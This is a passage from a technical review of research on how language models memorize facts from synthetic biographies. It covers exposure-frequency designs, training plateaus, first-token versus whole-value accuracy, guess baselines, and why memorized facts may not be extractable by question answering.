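Lu and Zhang replaced the power law with nine groups of equal size, in which each person appears 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 times, depending on the group. They tested 200 people from each group on six attributes, which gives 1,200 facts at every exposure count, including the highest. This is the best design for measuring how many exposures a model needs, or whether one training method needs more than another. Because they measure recall at known counts, readers can compare the recall curves of two methods and see how many more exposures one needs.

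An overall average from this design means little because it depends on which groups the researcher included. A model that recalled exactly the groups with 16 or more exposures would know 56 percent of the people but score 97 percent when weighted by frequency. Some groups may also provide little information. When Lu and Zhang mixed their biographies into web text, the models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, so recall in four of the nine groups was mostly near its minimum.

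*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) uses the same kind of design for passages from real books, with 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts that appear between 1 and 128 times. Real passages differ in difficulty, so the researchers first measured how well another model predicted each one and used the results to balance the groups. Invented biographies don't need this balancing, because random assignment makes the groups alike apart from small chance differences.

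A two-level or "celebrity" distribution is simpler still. A chosen group of people appears several times as often as everyone else, and people within each level are equally likely to appear. In one run, Zucchet and colleagues used 128,000 people and made 8,000 of them eight times as likely to appear as the others. By the end, the celebrities had appeared about 89 times each and the others about 11 times. The model answered correctly about the celebrities and got about 50 percent right for the rest. If its score for the celebrities was close to 100 percent, the per-person average was about 53 percent and the frequency-weighted average about 67 percent.

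This design works well for testing whether having some well-covered people in the data helps a model with everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li used it this way, giving celebrities several differently worded biographies. It is poorly suited to measuring how recall changes with exposure, because it includes only two levels of exposure.

### How a model starts to learn individual facts

Zucchet and colleagues give the most detailed account of how these frequencies affect training. Their standard model is a transformer with 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. It trained for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, so with 64,000 equally frequent people, each appeared about 32 times.

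Learning happened in three phases. In the first, which was very short, the model learned which values exist and how common they are. For example, it learned to end a sentence about a birthplace with a city, but not which city belonged to which person. At that point its value loss matched the baseline for a model with no information about individuals, which averages 9.8 bits per attribute for the value lists used.

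The loss then plateaued. While it stayed flat, the model's predictions about individuals did not improve, even though training on biographies continued. The model began to connect people with their own details only after the plateau, and recall then rose steadily.

The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, from 4,000 to 256,000. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations. The model might be stuck in a region where small changes to its weights barely reduce the loss, or it might need to see several biographies of the same person before it can associate the details with that person. They think the near-proportional growth supports the second explanation, because with more people, each one appears less often and the model takes longer to see several of their biographies. The same three phases appeared when they changed the learning rate, batch size and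 model size, and when they replaced attention with a different mechanism, so the plateau is unlikely to be specific to one setup.

A model can still be changing internally while its loss curve is flat. At each token, attention determines how much information a transformer takes from each earlier token. To predict Orla Voss's university, the model has to take information from her name as well as from the words "studied at". Zucchet and colleagues suspected that the model was learning to do this during the plateau. Until it does, the training signal from a wrong prediction goes mostly to irrelevant words instead of her name, and the model is slow to link her name to her university.

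They tested this with a method they call attention patching:

1. Train a reference model and save copies of it at several stages.
2. Start training a second model from scratch.
3. Throughout that training, replace the second model's attention weights with those a saved copy produces on the same text.
4. Compare how fast the second model learns with copies from different stages.

The second model learned faster with attention weights from later copies, and most of the improvement came from copies saved during the plateau. With weights from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. This suggests that attention was the obstacle, since otherwise the choice of copy should have mattered little.

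Copies from only 500 and 1,000 steps into training were worse than untrained ones. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to the words that name the attribute, which are enough to guess a typical value but not to identify the person. Direct measurements fit this account, since attention to the name first fell and then rose throughout the plateau. Those measurements are only correlations, as Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge. The patching experiment is stronger evidence because it tests how changing the attention weights affects learning.

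The model began making confident mistakes at about the same time as it began learning facts about individuals. Zucchet and colleagues also tested it on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Shortly after the plateau, its loss on these people rose above the baseline, which means it no longer gave each possible city its fair share of probability and instead gave too much to wrong ones. It was still less confident about these people than about those it had seen, so its confidence gives some indication of whether it has learned about a person.

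### Why some inequality helps and too much hurts

If the plateau lasts until the model has seen enough repeated biographies, making a small group of people appear more often should shorten it. The model can learn from these people how to connect a name with its details, then use the same skill for everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by training with α = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

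The plateau became shorter as α rose from zero, and was shortest between 0.6 and 0.8 for every population size. Above 0.8 it lengthened again, probably because the model was memorizing the few most frequent people instead of learning a method that worked for others. The optimum is approximate because the experiments covered only six values of α, with one run per setting to save compute.

Once the plateau is over, unequal sampling becomes a disadvantage. The test weights everyone equally, and the model soon learns the frequent people, so further progress depends on the rare ones. Equal sampling maximizes exposures for the least frequent people. The best α for final recall therefore depends on how much of the training the plateau would take up under equal sampling. It was higher when there were more people or fewer training steps.

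Some of this effect would occur even without a plateau, because concentrating the data gives at least some people enough exposures to be learned. In the worked example, people average 100 exposures. If a model needed 200 exposures to learn a person, it would learn nobody at α = 0, about 720 people at α = 0.7 and about 510 at α = 1. The effect that Zucchet and colleagues describe goes further, because a shorter plateau also leaves more time to learn the people who appear less often.

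This makes recall by exposure count harder to interpret. A person with eight exposures in a dataset that also contains people with 256 may be easier to learn than one in a dataset where everybody appears eight times, because training on the frequent people's biographies has already helped move the model past the plateau. In a summary of their work, Zucchet and colleagues also report that a model forgets the data it trained on during the plateau. If so, exposures early in training may contribute little to recall. A figure such as "30 exposures" therefore describes the whole training run, including who else was in the data, and not the fact alone.

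### Starting with fewer people

No fixed α is best for both phases, so Zucchet and colleagues tried changing the distribution during training. Their warm-up schedule trains the model on a subset of the people first and then on everyone, with equal frequencies in both stages. Starting with a small group should end the plateau early, and the equal frequencies afterwards should help the model learn about everyone else.

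The warm-up beat the best fixed power law, particularly with many people. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the warm-up model recalled 94.92 percent of values. The best warm-up settings used a large subset for a long time, so the gain might have come simply from having fewer people to learn. To test this, another model was trained on only 83,000 people from start to finish. It recalled 97.72 percent of their values, or 63.26 percent of the full population's values if the other 45,000 people count as failures. The warm-up model recalled far more in total, so leaving people out doesn't explain its success.

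The comparison is convincing for this dataset, although it rests on single runs. It is less clear whether the schedule would help with ordinary text. A model trained on web text learns many skills at once, and most of its training probably happens long after it has learned to look up a name. A warm-up would help only when the need to learn a new skill of this kind is still slowing the model's progress.

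By contrast, when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model only on new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing some original biographies back in helped only partly. The model's attention hardly changed, so they attribute the loss to new facts overwriting old ones in the layers that store them.

Further training on people the model had seen only rarely did no such damage. In the celebrity run with 128,000 people, fine-tuning on the 120,000 non-celebrities raised recall of their details from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This suggests that showing everyone occasionally and returning to the rare people later is safer than holding a group back until the end. The warm-up does hold people back, but it introduces them with plenty of training left and keeps the original group in the data.

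### When the model runs out of room

The models in these experiments were limited by training time rather than storage. The facts about the 64,000 people in the standard dataset amount to about 3.8 million bits, while a 44-million-parameter model could hold about 88 million at the two bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after long training. Unequal frequencies have different effects when a model is too small to store all the facts.

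Basareh and colleagues found that the smallest network able to learn every fact grew in much the same way with the number of facts, whether the facts were equally frequent or followed Zipf's law. Their networks trained for up to 40,000 steps, and even the rarest fact appeared in every step. The result shows that, with enough training, a model needs little extra capacity to store a skewed dataset, but it doesn't suggest that a model would learn a fact it had seen only ten times.

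Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found that when the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model gets fewer facts right than its capacity would allow. A power-law distribution makes the shortfall worse.

An extreme example shows how a model could waste capacity this way. Identifying one of 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits, but suppose the model has room for an average of only 3.8 bits per person. If it stores 3.8 bits about everybody, it can narrow the cities down to about 14 candidates per person, and its top prediction is right about 7 percent of the time. If it uses the same storage to keep all 7.6 bits for half the people and nothing for the others, it is right about 50 percent of the time, or seven times as often.

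Ye and colleagues' remedy is to prune the training data, using only the training loss to choose which facts to keep. The method aims to limit the number of facts and make their frequencies more equal. According to a summary of *Cram Less to Fit More* for general readers, it skips facts that take up space without being learnable and gives more emphasis to rare facts that the model can learn. On partly synthetic datasets, pruning raised accuracy to the limit set by the model's capacity. On Wikipedia text with labelled facts, a 110-million-parameter model memorized 1.3 times as many facts as with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the data.

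This result is compatible with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that unequal data can help, because the two studies concern different shortages. When a model has spare capacity but little training time, some inequality gets it past the plateau sooner. When it has too little capacity, unequal data wastes training on many repetitions of common facts and on occasional exposures to facts the model will never store. A researcher who finds poor recall of rare people should therefore establish which shortage is responsible. Training for longer should help if the model lacks exposures, and a larger model should help if it lacks capacity.

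These two tests can be hard to tell apart, because a larger model may also make better use of the same exposures. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tasks instead of facts, training small networks on a mixture of 32 numerical prediction tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks of every size could learn any single task alone, but in the mixture, the smaller ones used their neurons for frequent or simple tasks and did badly on the rare ones. Training up to ten times longer didn't help.

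To see why, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a long stretch of training and then presented many examples of it at once, keeping the total number of examples the same. A small network improved slightly at the rare task after each batch, but updates from the common tasks erased the improvement before the next batch arrived. A larger network kept part of what it had learned and could build on it.

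They then added an artificial comparison task to the ordinary pretraining text of OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. The larger models learned it at lower frequencies than the smaller ones. Spacing mattered here too, since models that saw 100 examples every 100 batches learned the task less well than models that saw one example per batch, although the total was the same.

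These tasks have a pattern that a model can learn, whereas a random birth city has none, so the results may not carry over exactly to biographies. If anything, a fact without a pattern seems more vulnerable, since no other example can help restore it. In the worked example, person 1 appears about once every 10 biographies and person 10,000 about once every 100,000, which leaves time for many other updates to interfere between appearances. Exposure counts don't capture this spacing, so a description of the dataset should include both. Lu and Zhang shuffle all their biographies into a single stream, which spreads each person's biographies over the whole of training.

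When pruning removes a person's biographies, the model is not trained on that person at all, and Zucchet and colleagues' models gave confident wrong answers about such people. Pruning can therefore increase the number of correct answers without making the model any more likely to show uncertainty about the rest. A test of pruning on invented people should score the full original population, as in the run with 83,000 people, and report the model's confidence about the people pruning removed.

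## What a correct first token shows

First-token accuracy is the share of tested facts for which a model's top prediction at the start of the value is the value's correct first token. Scoring one fact takes four steps:

1. Take a sentence that states the fact, such as "Orla Denham Voss was born on June 14, 1987", and cut it just before the value.
2. Run the model once on what is left, "Orla Denham Voss was born on".
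3. Find the token to which the model gives the highest probability.
4. Compare it with the first token of the value, which here is "June".

The rest of the date plays no part. A model that would have continued with "June 3, 2051" gets full credit.

The prompt should end before the space that precedes the answer. GPT-2's tokenizer joins a space to the word that follows it, so "June" with its leading space is a single token. If the prompt ends with a space, the model has to predict "June" without one, which hardly ever occurs there in the training text. The model can then fail on a fact it has learned.

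### Why testers use the first token

First-token accuracy takes little work to compute. It needs no fine-tuning and no generated text, so nobody has to work out where an answer ends, which can be difficult. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, a 2025 paper on what different layers of a model do, had to use a second language model to judge which words were the answer. In its example, the prompt is "The capital of USA is", and a model might continue with "New York and it is awesome".

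Measuring whole-value accuracy can take as little compute as measuring first-token accuracy. A transformer predicts the next token at every position of its input in one run, so the tester can input the complete sentence and check whether the top prediction is correct for each token of the value. This gives the same result as having the model generate the value with greedy decoding, because the generated text and the correct text are identical until the first mistake. The one complication is that when a value is also the beginning of another, as "University of Houston" is of "University of Houston–Downtown", the tester also has to check the token after the value.

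The better reason for looking at the first token is that it is often the only one that requires the model to know about the person. To write "Princeton, NJ", the model must connect the person with Princeton, but it can add "NJ" just from knowing the list of cities. Completing the name is also much easier to learn. With 100,000 people and 200 cities, the biographies of about 500 people contain "Princeton, NJ", but only a person's own biographies connect her with the city. Zucchet and colleagues call these two skills recall and completion, and they treat the first token of a value as the main position for testing recall.

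An experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li shows how strongly a model can rely on completion. They trained a BERT-type model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides of each gap. For a birthplace such as Bellevue, WA, the model learned to predict each half from the other and largely failed to connect the city with the person. It did much better on birth dates, whose month, day and year don't help to predict each other, and on majors, many of which are single words.

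*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* also reports that when a model trained on ordinary text correctly recalls a fact several tokens long, the first token needs more layers of processing than the later ones. This fits the idea that the first token is the hardest part of recall. However, later tokens also needed fewer layers when the model recalled a wrong answer, so the pattern doesn't show whether a model knows the fact.

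*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests the first token more directly, using short factual questions. When a model answers wrongly, the researchers supply the correct first token and count how many errors this corrects. They interpret the corrected errors as failures of recall, meaning that the model had the fact but couldn't begin the answer, and compare them with the errors the model can fix by reasoning.

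A cue can also give the answer away. If only one city on a list begins with "Prince", a model that has never read about a person will complete her birthplace correctly from that cue. On invented biographies, recovery after a cue would therefore be weak evidence of stored facts unless the tester also tested cues for people missing from the training data.

### How much of the value is left

The two scores are related by a simple product:

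whole-value accuracy = first-token accuracy × the share of those cases in which the rest is also right

The second factor can't exceed 1, so under greedy decoding whole-value accuracy can't be higher than first-token accuracy. A model that gets 60 percent of first tokens right can get at most 60 percent of whole values right, and it could get almost none.

The ceiling does not hold for beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Suppose the correct answer is "Rice University", and a model gives "University" a probability of 40 percent as the first token and "Rice" 30 percent. The 40 percent is spread over many names, none of which gets more than 2 percent, while "Rice" almost always leads to "Rice University". Beam search then finds the correct answer, although the first-token test marks the model wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li generated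 answers with a beam of four, but they report similar results without it.

How much a correct first token shows depends on how much of the answer comes after it. In a birth date, most of the information comes after the first token. GPT-2's tokenizer makes each month a single token, so a first-token test of "June 14, 1987" tests only the month, which carries log₂ 12, or about 3.6, of the 16 bits in a bioS birth date. A model that had learned everybody's birth month and nothing else would score 100 percent on this test. It would have to guess among 28 days and 200 years, so it would get about one full date in 5,600 right.

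Giving partial credit for each correct token, as El Feghali and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. If "June 14, 1987" is four tokens (month, day, comma and year), the model that has learned only the months gets the month and the comma right every time and scores about 51 percent. The same model would score 100 percent on first-token accuracy and 0.02 percent if the whole date had to be correct.

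Asking a model only for the year can fail to detect a year it has stored. In a companion paper on what models can do with stored facts, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may answer a question about somebody's birth date perfectly and still do badly when asked only for the year. Their training text always gave the month and day first, and the model had to write these before it could produce the year. A fairer test leaves the correct month and day in the prompt ("Orla Denham Voss was born on June 14,") and scores the next token. Scoring the month, day and year this way gives three numbers, each measuring something the model had to recall.

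University names pose a different problem because many of them start with the same word. In bioS, a classifier that always picks the most common first token, "University", is right 37.0 percent of the time, which corresponds to about 111 of the 300 universities. For people who attended one of these, the first token narrows the possibilities from 300 to 111. This provides 1.4 bits of information, and the remaining 6.8 bits come later in the name. For somebody who went to Rice, the first token may be enough to identify the university, a difference that average first-token accuracy does not show.

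*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) found the same problem in a collection of 47 relations, such as a person's mother or university. Of the 69 universities listed, 29 have names that begin with "University". Standard practice is to count that word as correct, although it is poor evidence that the model knows which university a person attended.

To measure the problem, that paper uses a collapse rate, the fraction of a relation's distinct values that share their first token with another value. The rate is 45 percent for universities. It is 58 percent for fathers and 61 percent for mothers, presumably because many parents share a first name. The rate exceeds 25 percent for only six of the 47 relations, so most are not badly affected.

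The collapse rate and the guess baseline measure different problems, and a dataset can have either one without much of the other. A high collapse rate means that a correct first token often leaves the value undecided, while a high guess baseline means that a model can often get the first token right without knowing the person. For example, if 100 equally common values form 50 pairs, each with its own shared first token, the collapse rate is 100 percent, but a model that always guesses the same token is right only 2 percent of the time.

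### What a model can score by guessing

The table compares Allen-Zhu and Li's first-token baselines for all six bioS attributes with the whole-value baselines. The last two columns show what a model would score if it knew the complete value for 40 percent of people and guessed the most common value or first token for everyone else.

| Attribute | Guess baseline, first token | Guess baseline, whole value | First-token score if 40% known | Whole-value score if 40% known |
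|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 8.3% | 0.001% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Birth city | 2.5% | 0.5% | 41.5% | 40.3% |
| University | 37.0% | 0.33% | 62.2% | 40.2% |
| Major | 4.0% | 1.0% | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| Employer | 1.5% | 0.38% | 40.9% | 40.2% |
| Work city | 14.8% | 13.7% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Average | 11.4% | 2.7% | 46.8% | 41.6% |

If a model knows each value either completely or not at all, first-token accuracy is a good substitute for whole-value accuracy on most of these attributes. The exception is university, with a gap of 22 points. The high baseline for work city has little to do with scoring only the first token, since always guessing New York does nearly as well on the whole value. The extra point probably comes from other cities that begin with "New", such as New Brunswick, where bioS places employees of Johnson & Johnson.

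A simple correction removes the expected effect of guessing. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the facts and guesses the rest with success rate *b*. Its accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*, which rearranges to

*k* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

The correction can change which attribute seems better known. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on a single biography per person, with the full name in every sentence. A classifier that read the model's internal state just before the first value in the biography got 67.3 percent of first tokens right for universities and 52.1 percent for birth cities. The corrected figures are 48 and 51 percent, so the 15-point lead for universities disappears. In their basic dataset, where the name appears only once, the correction lowers the classifier's score for universities from 38.0 to 1.6 percent.

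The correction adjusts for lucky guesses but not for partial knowledge, so a model that knows only birth months scores 100 percent both before and after it.

The standard correction also assumes that a model outputs the most common token for anyone it hasn't learned about. This may be true only early in training, before the confident mistakes that Zucchet and colleagues observed begin. Suppose a model that makes such mistakes gives an unfamiliar person the university of another person chosen at random. Its first token would then be right about 14 percent of the time (0.37², plus a little for the other tokens) instead of 37 percent. A raw score of 50 percent would mean that the model had learned 42 percent of the universities, but the standard correction would give 21 percent. If the model had learned none of them, the corrected score would be negative.

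It is therefore better to measure *b* than to calculate it. A tester can do this by running the same test on a few thousand extra people who are not in the training data. The model's accuracy on these people is its success rate when it can't know the answer. This estimate may still be slightly off for people the model has seen a few times and half learned, but it is closer than a calculation that assumes a perfect guesser.

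Unequal exposure also changes the baseline, which has to use the same weights as the score. With 10,000 people and α = 1, about 10 percent of all biographies describe person 1. A model that ignored names and always answered with person 1's employer would be right more than 10 percent of the time on a test weighted by training frequency, but only about 0.4 percent of the time on a test that weighted everyone equally.

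Finally, the correction makes random error 1.6 times as large, because it divides by 1 − 0.37. With 200 people and a raw score of 50 percent, the standard error rises from about 3.5 points to 5.6. This matters when comparing two models whose scores differ by only a few points.

### The same fact with another tokenizer

The first token depends on the tokenizer and on how the dataset writes the value, so the same knowledge can produce different scores. The table shows this for bioS birth dates, which contain 16 bits of information in any format.

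| Written form | How the tokenizer splits it | What the first token contains | Bits | Guess baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2, 1996 | Whole words and numbers | The month | 3.6 | 8.3% |
| 2 October 1996 | Whole words and numbers | The day | 4.8 | 3.6% |
| 2 October 1996 | Numbers digit by digit | The first digit of the day | 2.3 | 39% |
| 1996-10-02 | Whole numbers | The year | 7.6 | 0.5% |
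| 1996-10-02 | Numbers digit by digit | The first digit of the year | 1.0 | 50% |

A model that has learned every date scores 100 percent in each row, while one that has learned none scores between 0.5 and 50 percent, depending on the row. Two papers could both report "first-token accuracy on birth dates" for the same people and be measuring quite different things.

The first token of some values carries no information. Every salary in the data of El Feghali and colleagues starts with a dollar sign. If the tokenizer makes that sign a separate token, a model that had learned nobody's salary would get a perfect score on a first-token test of salaries. Exact match, their main score, avoids this problem.

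A tokenizer that splits names into short pieces can cause a milder form of the same problem, because more names then begin with the same piece. A small vocabulary makes such splits more likely. When Lu and Zhang mixed their biographies into web text, they used a vocabulary of 16,000 tokens that includes parts of words. The first token was still enough to identify a city or a major, but the universities in their test had 41 distinct first tokens between them and the companies had 50. Their lists held 200 to 300 values, so picking one takes between 7.6 and 8.2 bits, while a choice among 41 tokens carries at most 5.4.

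A first-token test can also mark a correct answer wrong. If the answer key has "October 2, 1996" and the model starts with "2 October", the comparison fails. The same happens if the model writes "the University of Kansas" and the key has no "the". When scoring answers to questions, Allen-Zhu and Li don't count synonyms or partial matches as correct, because they want to measure precise extraction. This is harmless with template text, since the model has seen each value in only one form. It can cause errors with their Llama-written biographies, which contain dates such as "2nd October 1996", and with web text, where the same value appears in many forms.

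Accepting several first tokens for each fact helps with this, but it also makes guessing easier, so the baseline has to be recalculated. The tester can instead compare the model's probabilities only among the tokens that can begin a value on the list, so that a harmless "the" doesn't count as an error. This doesn't help with "2 October" unless the tester adds that form to the list.

### How far the two scores agree

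Researchers disagree about whether the difference matters enough to report both scores. Allen-Zhu and Li plot first-token accuracy on biographies during training and leave out the whole-attribute curves because, according to a footnote, they are similar. Zucchet and colleagues count a value as correct only if every token is right. They call this conservative because it guarantees that the model has correctly predicted every token that requires recall. A model that got only the first token wrong would score zero.

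*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, a 2025 study of 10,000 invented people, also uses exact match, with part of the biography as the prompt. This score could be too strict for birth cities, which are made up and randomly assigned a state, as in "Amyville, GA". A model that connects a person with Amyville but hasn't yet learned that Amyville is in Georgia fails the test, even though the missing fact is about the city rather than the person. This should matter only early in training, because about 50 people share each city, so the model soon learns which state it is in.

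Allen-Zhu and Li's footnote is plausible for their experiments. By the end of training, their models predicted well over 99 percent of the tokens in the six attributes correctly. If a value has four tokens and the model gets each wrong less than 1 percent of the time, it gets the whole value wrong less than 4 percent of the time, so the two scores must be close. Midway through training they can differ more, but averaging over the six attributes removes much of the difference. In the example where the model has learned 40 percent of people, the averages differ by only five points, so their plotted curves would look similar.

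That doesn't make the scores interchangeable for a single attribute or for a model that has only partly learned its facts. Studies of rare facts are mostly about such models. Lu and Zhang, who use first-token accuracy as their main score and whole values as a check, point out that one score is not a rescaled version of the other. Converting a first-token score into a whole-value score requires further information about the model.

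In their main figure on fine-tuning, Allen-Zhu and Li report first-token accuracy for people whose questions were in the training data, but whole-answer accuracy for everyone else. A model that only guessed would average 11.4 percent on the first measure and 2.7 percent on the second. The gap they found between the two groups is far larger than the difference between these guessing rates, so the mismatch doesn't undermine their conclusion that a model can memorize biographies without being able to answer questions about them. The mismatch would matter if the gap were only a few points.

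Allen-Zhu and Li give the most detailed comparison of the two scores, using classifiers they call probes. Position probes read the model's state just before each of the six values in a biography, and other probes read it after an input that contains only the person's name. For five of the attributes, Allen-Zhu and Li trained one probe to predict the first token and another to pick the whole value from the list. For the position probes, the two scores largely agree. The main exception is longer values such as universities, where the whole-value probe falls short of 100 percent even when the first-token probe nearly reaches it.

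This shortfall may arise because the model has not stored the rest of the name, or because it has stored it but not yet retrieved it. Just before the value, the model only needs to produce "University". It can retrieve "Berkeley" after it has written "University of California,". Allen-Zhu and Li favour the second explanation because they had found that models have difficulty retrieving the later part of a value on its own. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* similarly argues that the last layer mainly represents the next token and may not represent the ones after it. A low score from a whole-value probe is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than a wrong answer from the model itself.

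A result from Lu and Zhang supports this caution. They trained a classifier on a small control model's state just before the value, and it recovered only about half of the facts that the model could generate. The same method applied to the state at the person's name did no better than chance for any of their models. They decided not to use trained probes.

The comparison leaves out the birth date, the attribute for which the first token gives the least of the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li trained only a first-token classifier for it, because there are 67,200 possible dates and only 50,000 people to train the classifier on. Their companion paper partly fills the gap. With five shuffled and reworded biographies per person, a fine-tuned model gave the full birth date correctly for nearly 100 percent of the people in the test, so at least this well-trained model had learned the day and year as well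 as the month.

### Choosing values that suit the test

Dataset builders can avoid most of these problems. The simplest remedy is to give every value of an attribute a different first token. The tester runs the tokenizer over the list, groups the values by first token and replaces values until no two share one. Putting the distinctive word first also helps. Lu and Zhang's UKami University would be easier to test than a University of Kami, at least with a tokenizer that keeps the invented word whole. However, a list built this way looks less like a list of real universities.

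A tester using an existing dataset can score only the values whose first token is unique. A model that outputs "University" for everybody then gets no credit, since none of the remaining names begin with that token. In bioS this removes more than a third of the people from the university test, but for the others a correct first token is much stronger evidence that the model has learned the person's university.

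When a value is a single token, first-token accuracy equals whole-value accuracy. The cities and majors in Lu and Zhang's biography-only experiments are single tokens, but the birth dates are not, so for dates the main score measures only whether the model knows the month. Giving each of 67,200 dates its own token would be impractical, but a dataset could state the month, day and year in separate sentences and treat them as three attributes. However, a dataset with only one-token values can't show how a model completes the long names that are common in real text.

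A report should always give the guess baseline for each attribute, computed with the tokenizer it used, and the model's score on people absent from the training data. It should also give whole-value accuracy, which the tester can compute from the same run of the model by leaving the value in the sentence.

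## When a model completes the biography but cannot answer the question

A model can get every token of a value right when completing its training text and still be unable to produce the fact in another context. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model that completed its training biographies almost perfectly correctly answered fewer than one in ten questions about the same facts.

### The question test

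The experiment has three stages:

1. Train a model from scratch on biographies of all 100,000 bioS people.
2. Fine-tune it on questions and answers about 50,000 of them (the training half), with one question for each of the six attributes, such as "What is the birth city of Orla Denham Voss?"
3. Ask the same six questions about the other 50,000 people (the test half), and accept only answers that match in full.

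The training half teaches the model what the questions mean, and the score comes from the test half.

In the basic dataset, each person has one fixed biography, which the model was trained on about 540 times. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a first-token accuracy above 99 percent on the biographies by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning on questions about half of the people could then teach the model nearly all of those answers, but it scored an average of 9.7 percent on questions about the other half.

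Two attributes account for most of that 9.7 percent. The model gave the right birth date for 33 percent of people and the right work city for 13.8 percent, the latter almost exactly the guess baseline. It got 4.0 percent of majors, 2.3 percent of universities and 1.1 percent of employers right, each only slightly better than guessing.

The fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause of the failure. The same fine-tuning works very well on a model trained on more varied biographies, so the questions are learnable. Fine-tuning probably didn't overwrite the facts either, because Allen-Zhu and Li also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them, and this helped only slightly. More capacity and more training didn't help. A model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after training on each biography 1,350 times.

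"First-token accuracy" can be measured on biographies or on questions. On biographies, the model predicts the first token of a value from all the text before it, while on questions it predicts the first token of the answer from the question alone. Allen-Zhu and Li treat the biography score as a measure of memorization and the question score as a loose estimate of how well the model can answer. A paper that reports "99 percent first-token accuracy" without giving the prompt could mean either score.

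Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure when they looked inside the model for only the first token of each answer, so scoring whole answers doesn't explain the gap.

### What varied biographies change

Allen-Zhu and Li next changed the biographies but kept the model and the number of training steps the same. With five biographies per person, each reworded and shuffled, the average score on the test half rose from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. Training still covered each person about 540 times, but these were now split across five texts, or roughly 108 times per text.

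The table shows the results for employers, which a model can rarely get right by guessing. The question scores come from Allen-Zhu and Li's companion paper. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could predict the employer's first token from the model's internal state near the start of the biography.

| Biographies of each person | Employer questions answered correctly | Employer readable near the start |
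|---|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| One, with the full name in every sentence | 50.5% | 53.1% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Five orders of the same sentences | 90.5% | 97.0% |
| Five wordings in the same order | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 95.1% | 99.9% |

For questions about employers, varying the order of the sentences helped far more than varying their wording. Training on five orders of the same sentences gave 90.5 percent accuracy, while five wordings in one order gave only 10.2 percent. Rewording made more difference for universities, where shuffling alone reached 58.3 percent and shuffling with rewording reached 91.3 percent. Repeating the person's full name also helped a great deal, even though the model still trained on only one fixed text about each person.

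Putting each person's sentences in a random order that stayed fixed during training lowered average accuracy across all attributes from 9.7 to 4.4 percent. This is probably because the birth date no longer always came right after the name, so the model lost its one real advantage in the basic dataset.

### Predicting the employer from the birth date

The table's last column comes from the position probe described earlier, a classifier trained to predict all six attributes from each of the six positions. Allen-Zhu and Li apply it before any fine-tuning, so it shows how the model stored the facts during pretraining.

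In the basic dataset, the employer is the fifth attribute. The probe predicted the employer's first token 1.2 percent of the time just before the birth city, 1.3 percent before the university and 2.4 percent before the major, against a guessing baseline of 1.5 percent. Just before the employer, accuracy was 99.5 percent. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, the probe could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the first value appeared.

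Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model trained on fixed text was predicting each value from the earlier ones. Suppose Orla Voss's biography always gives her birthday, Tucson, Rice University and Geology before it mentions Siemens. The model can then learn that someone with this birthday, city, university and major works for Siemens, without connecting Siemens to her name. A question that contains only her name leaves out the details the model would need to predict Siemens.

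This shortcut works because the earlier values usually identify the person. The 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities form about 13.4 million combinations, so fewer than 1% of the 100,000 people share both with someone else. The fixed wording also helps identify the person. By the third sentence, the model no longer needs the name, and training does not penalize the model for ignoring it.

The birth date is the exception, because only the name and a short phrase come before it. That explains why the model recalled it best when asked. The score was still only 33 percent, perhaps because the model had partly tied the date to the particular phrase used in each person's biography.

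Shuffling the sentences removes the shortcut. If the employer sometimes comes before the birth date, the model can't rely on the birth date to predict the employer, and the name is the only clue that is always available.

In shuffled text, the first value is the employer for one person in six, so a probe that could read only the value about to appear would score about 18 percent. The table's figure for a single shuffle, 21.4 percent, is only slightly higher. This explains how the model could do so badly on questions when the probe seemed to find something.

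The position probe has another weakness. The words "worked for" come just before the employer, so the sudden jump might mean only that the model doesn't look up an employer until it has to predict one. Such a model could still have a good link from the name to the employer. Lu and Zhang's small control model seems to have worked this way, since it could generate many facts that no classifier could read at the name.

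Allen-Zhu and Li's other probe, which uses only the name, helps somewhat in deciding between the two readings. Its accuracy closely follows the question scores across the datasets. Fine-tuning can teach the model to answer questions about the facts when the probe can recover them from the name, but mostly fails otherwise. This match makes the explanation convincing, since a low probe score alone would leave the other reading open.

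Repetition does not by itself cause this failure. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters memorize bare pairs of names joined by a meaningless marker, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". After 20 passes over 100 such facts for each of five relations, the model answered 36 percent of ordinary prompts correctly. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 of the facts with a single meaningful prompt, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" It then scored 76 percent on the facts left out of this fine-tuning. More repetition before fine-tuning improved the result.

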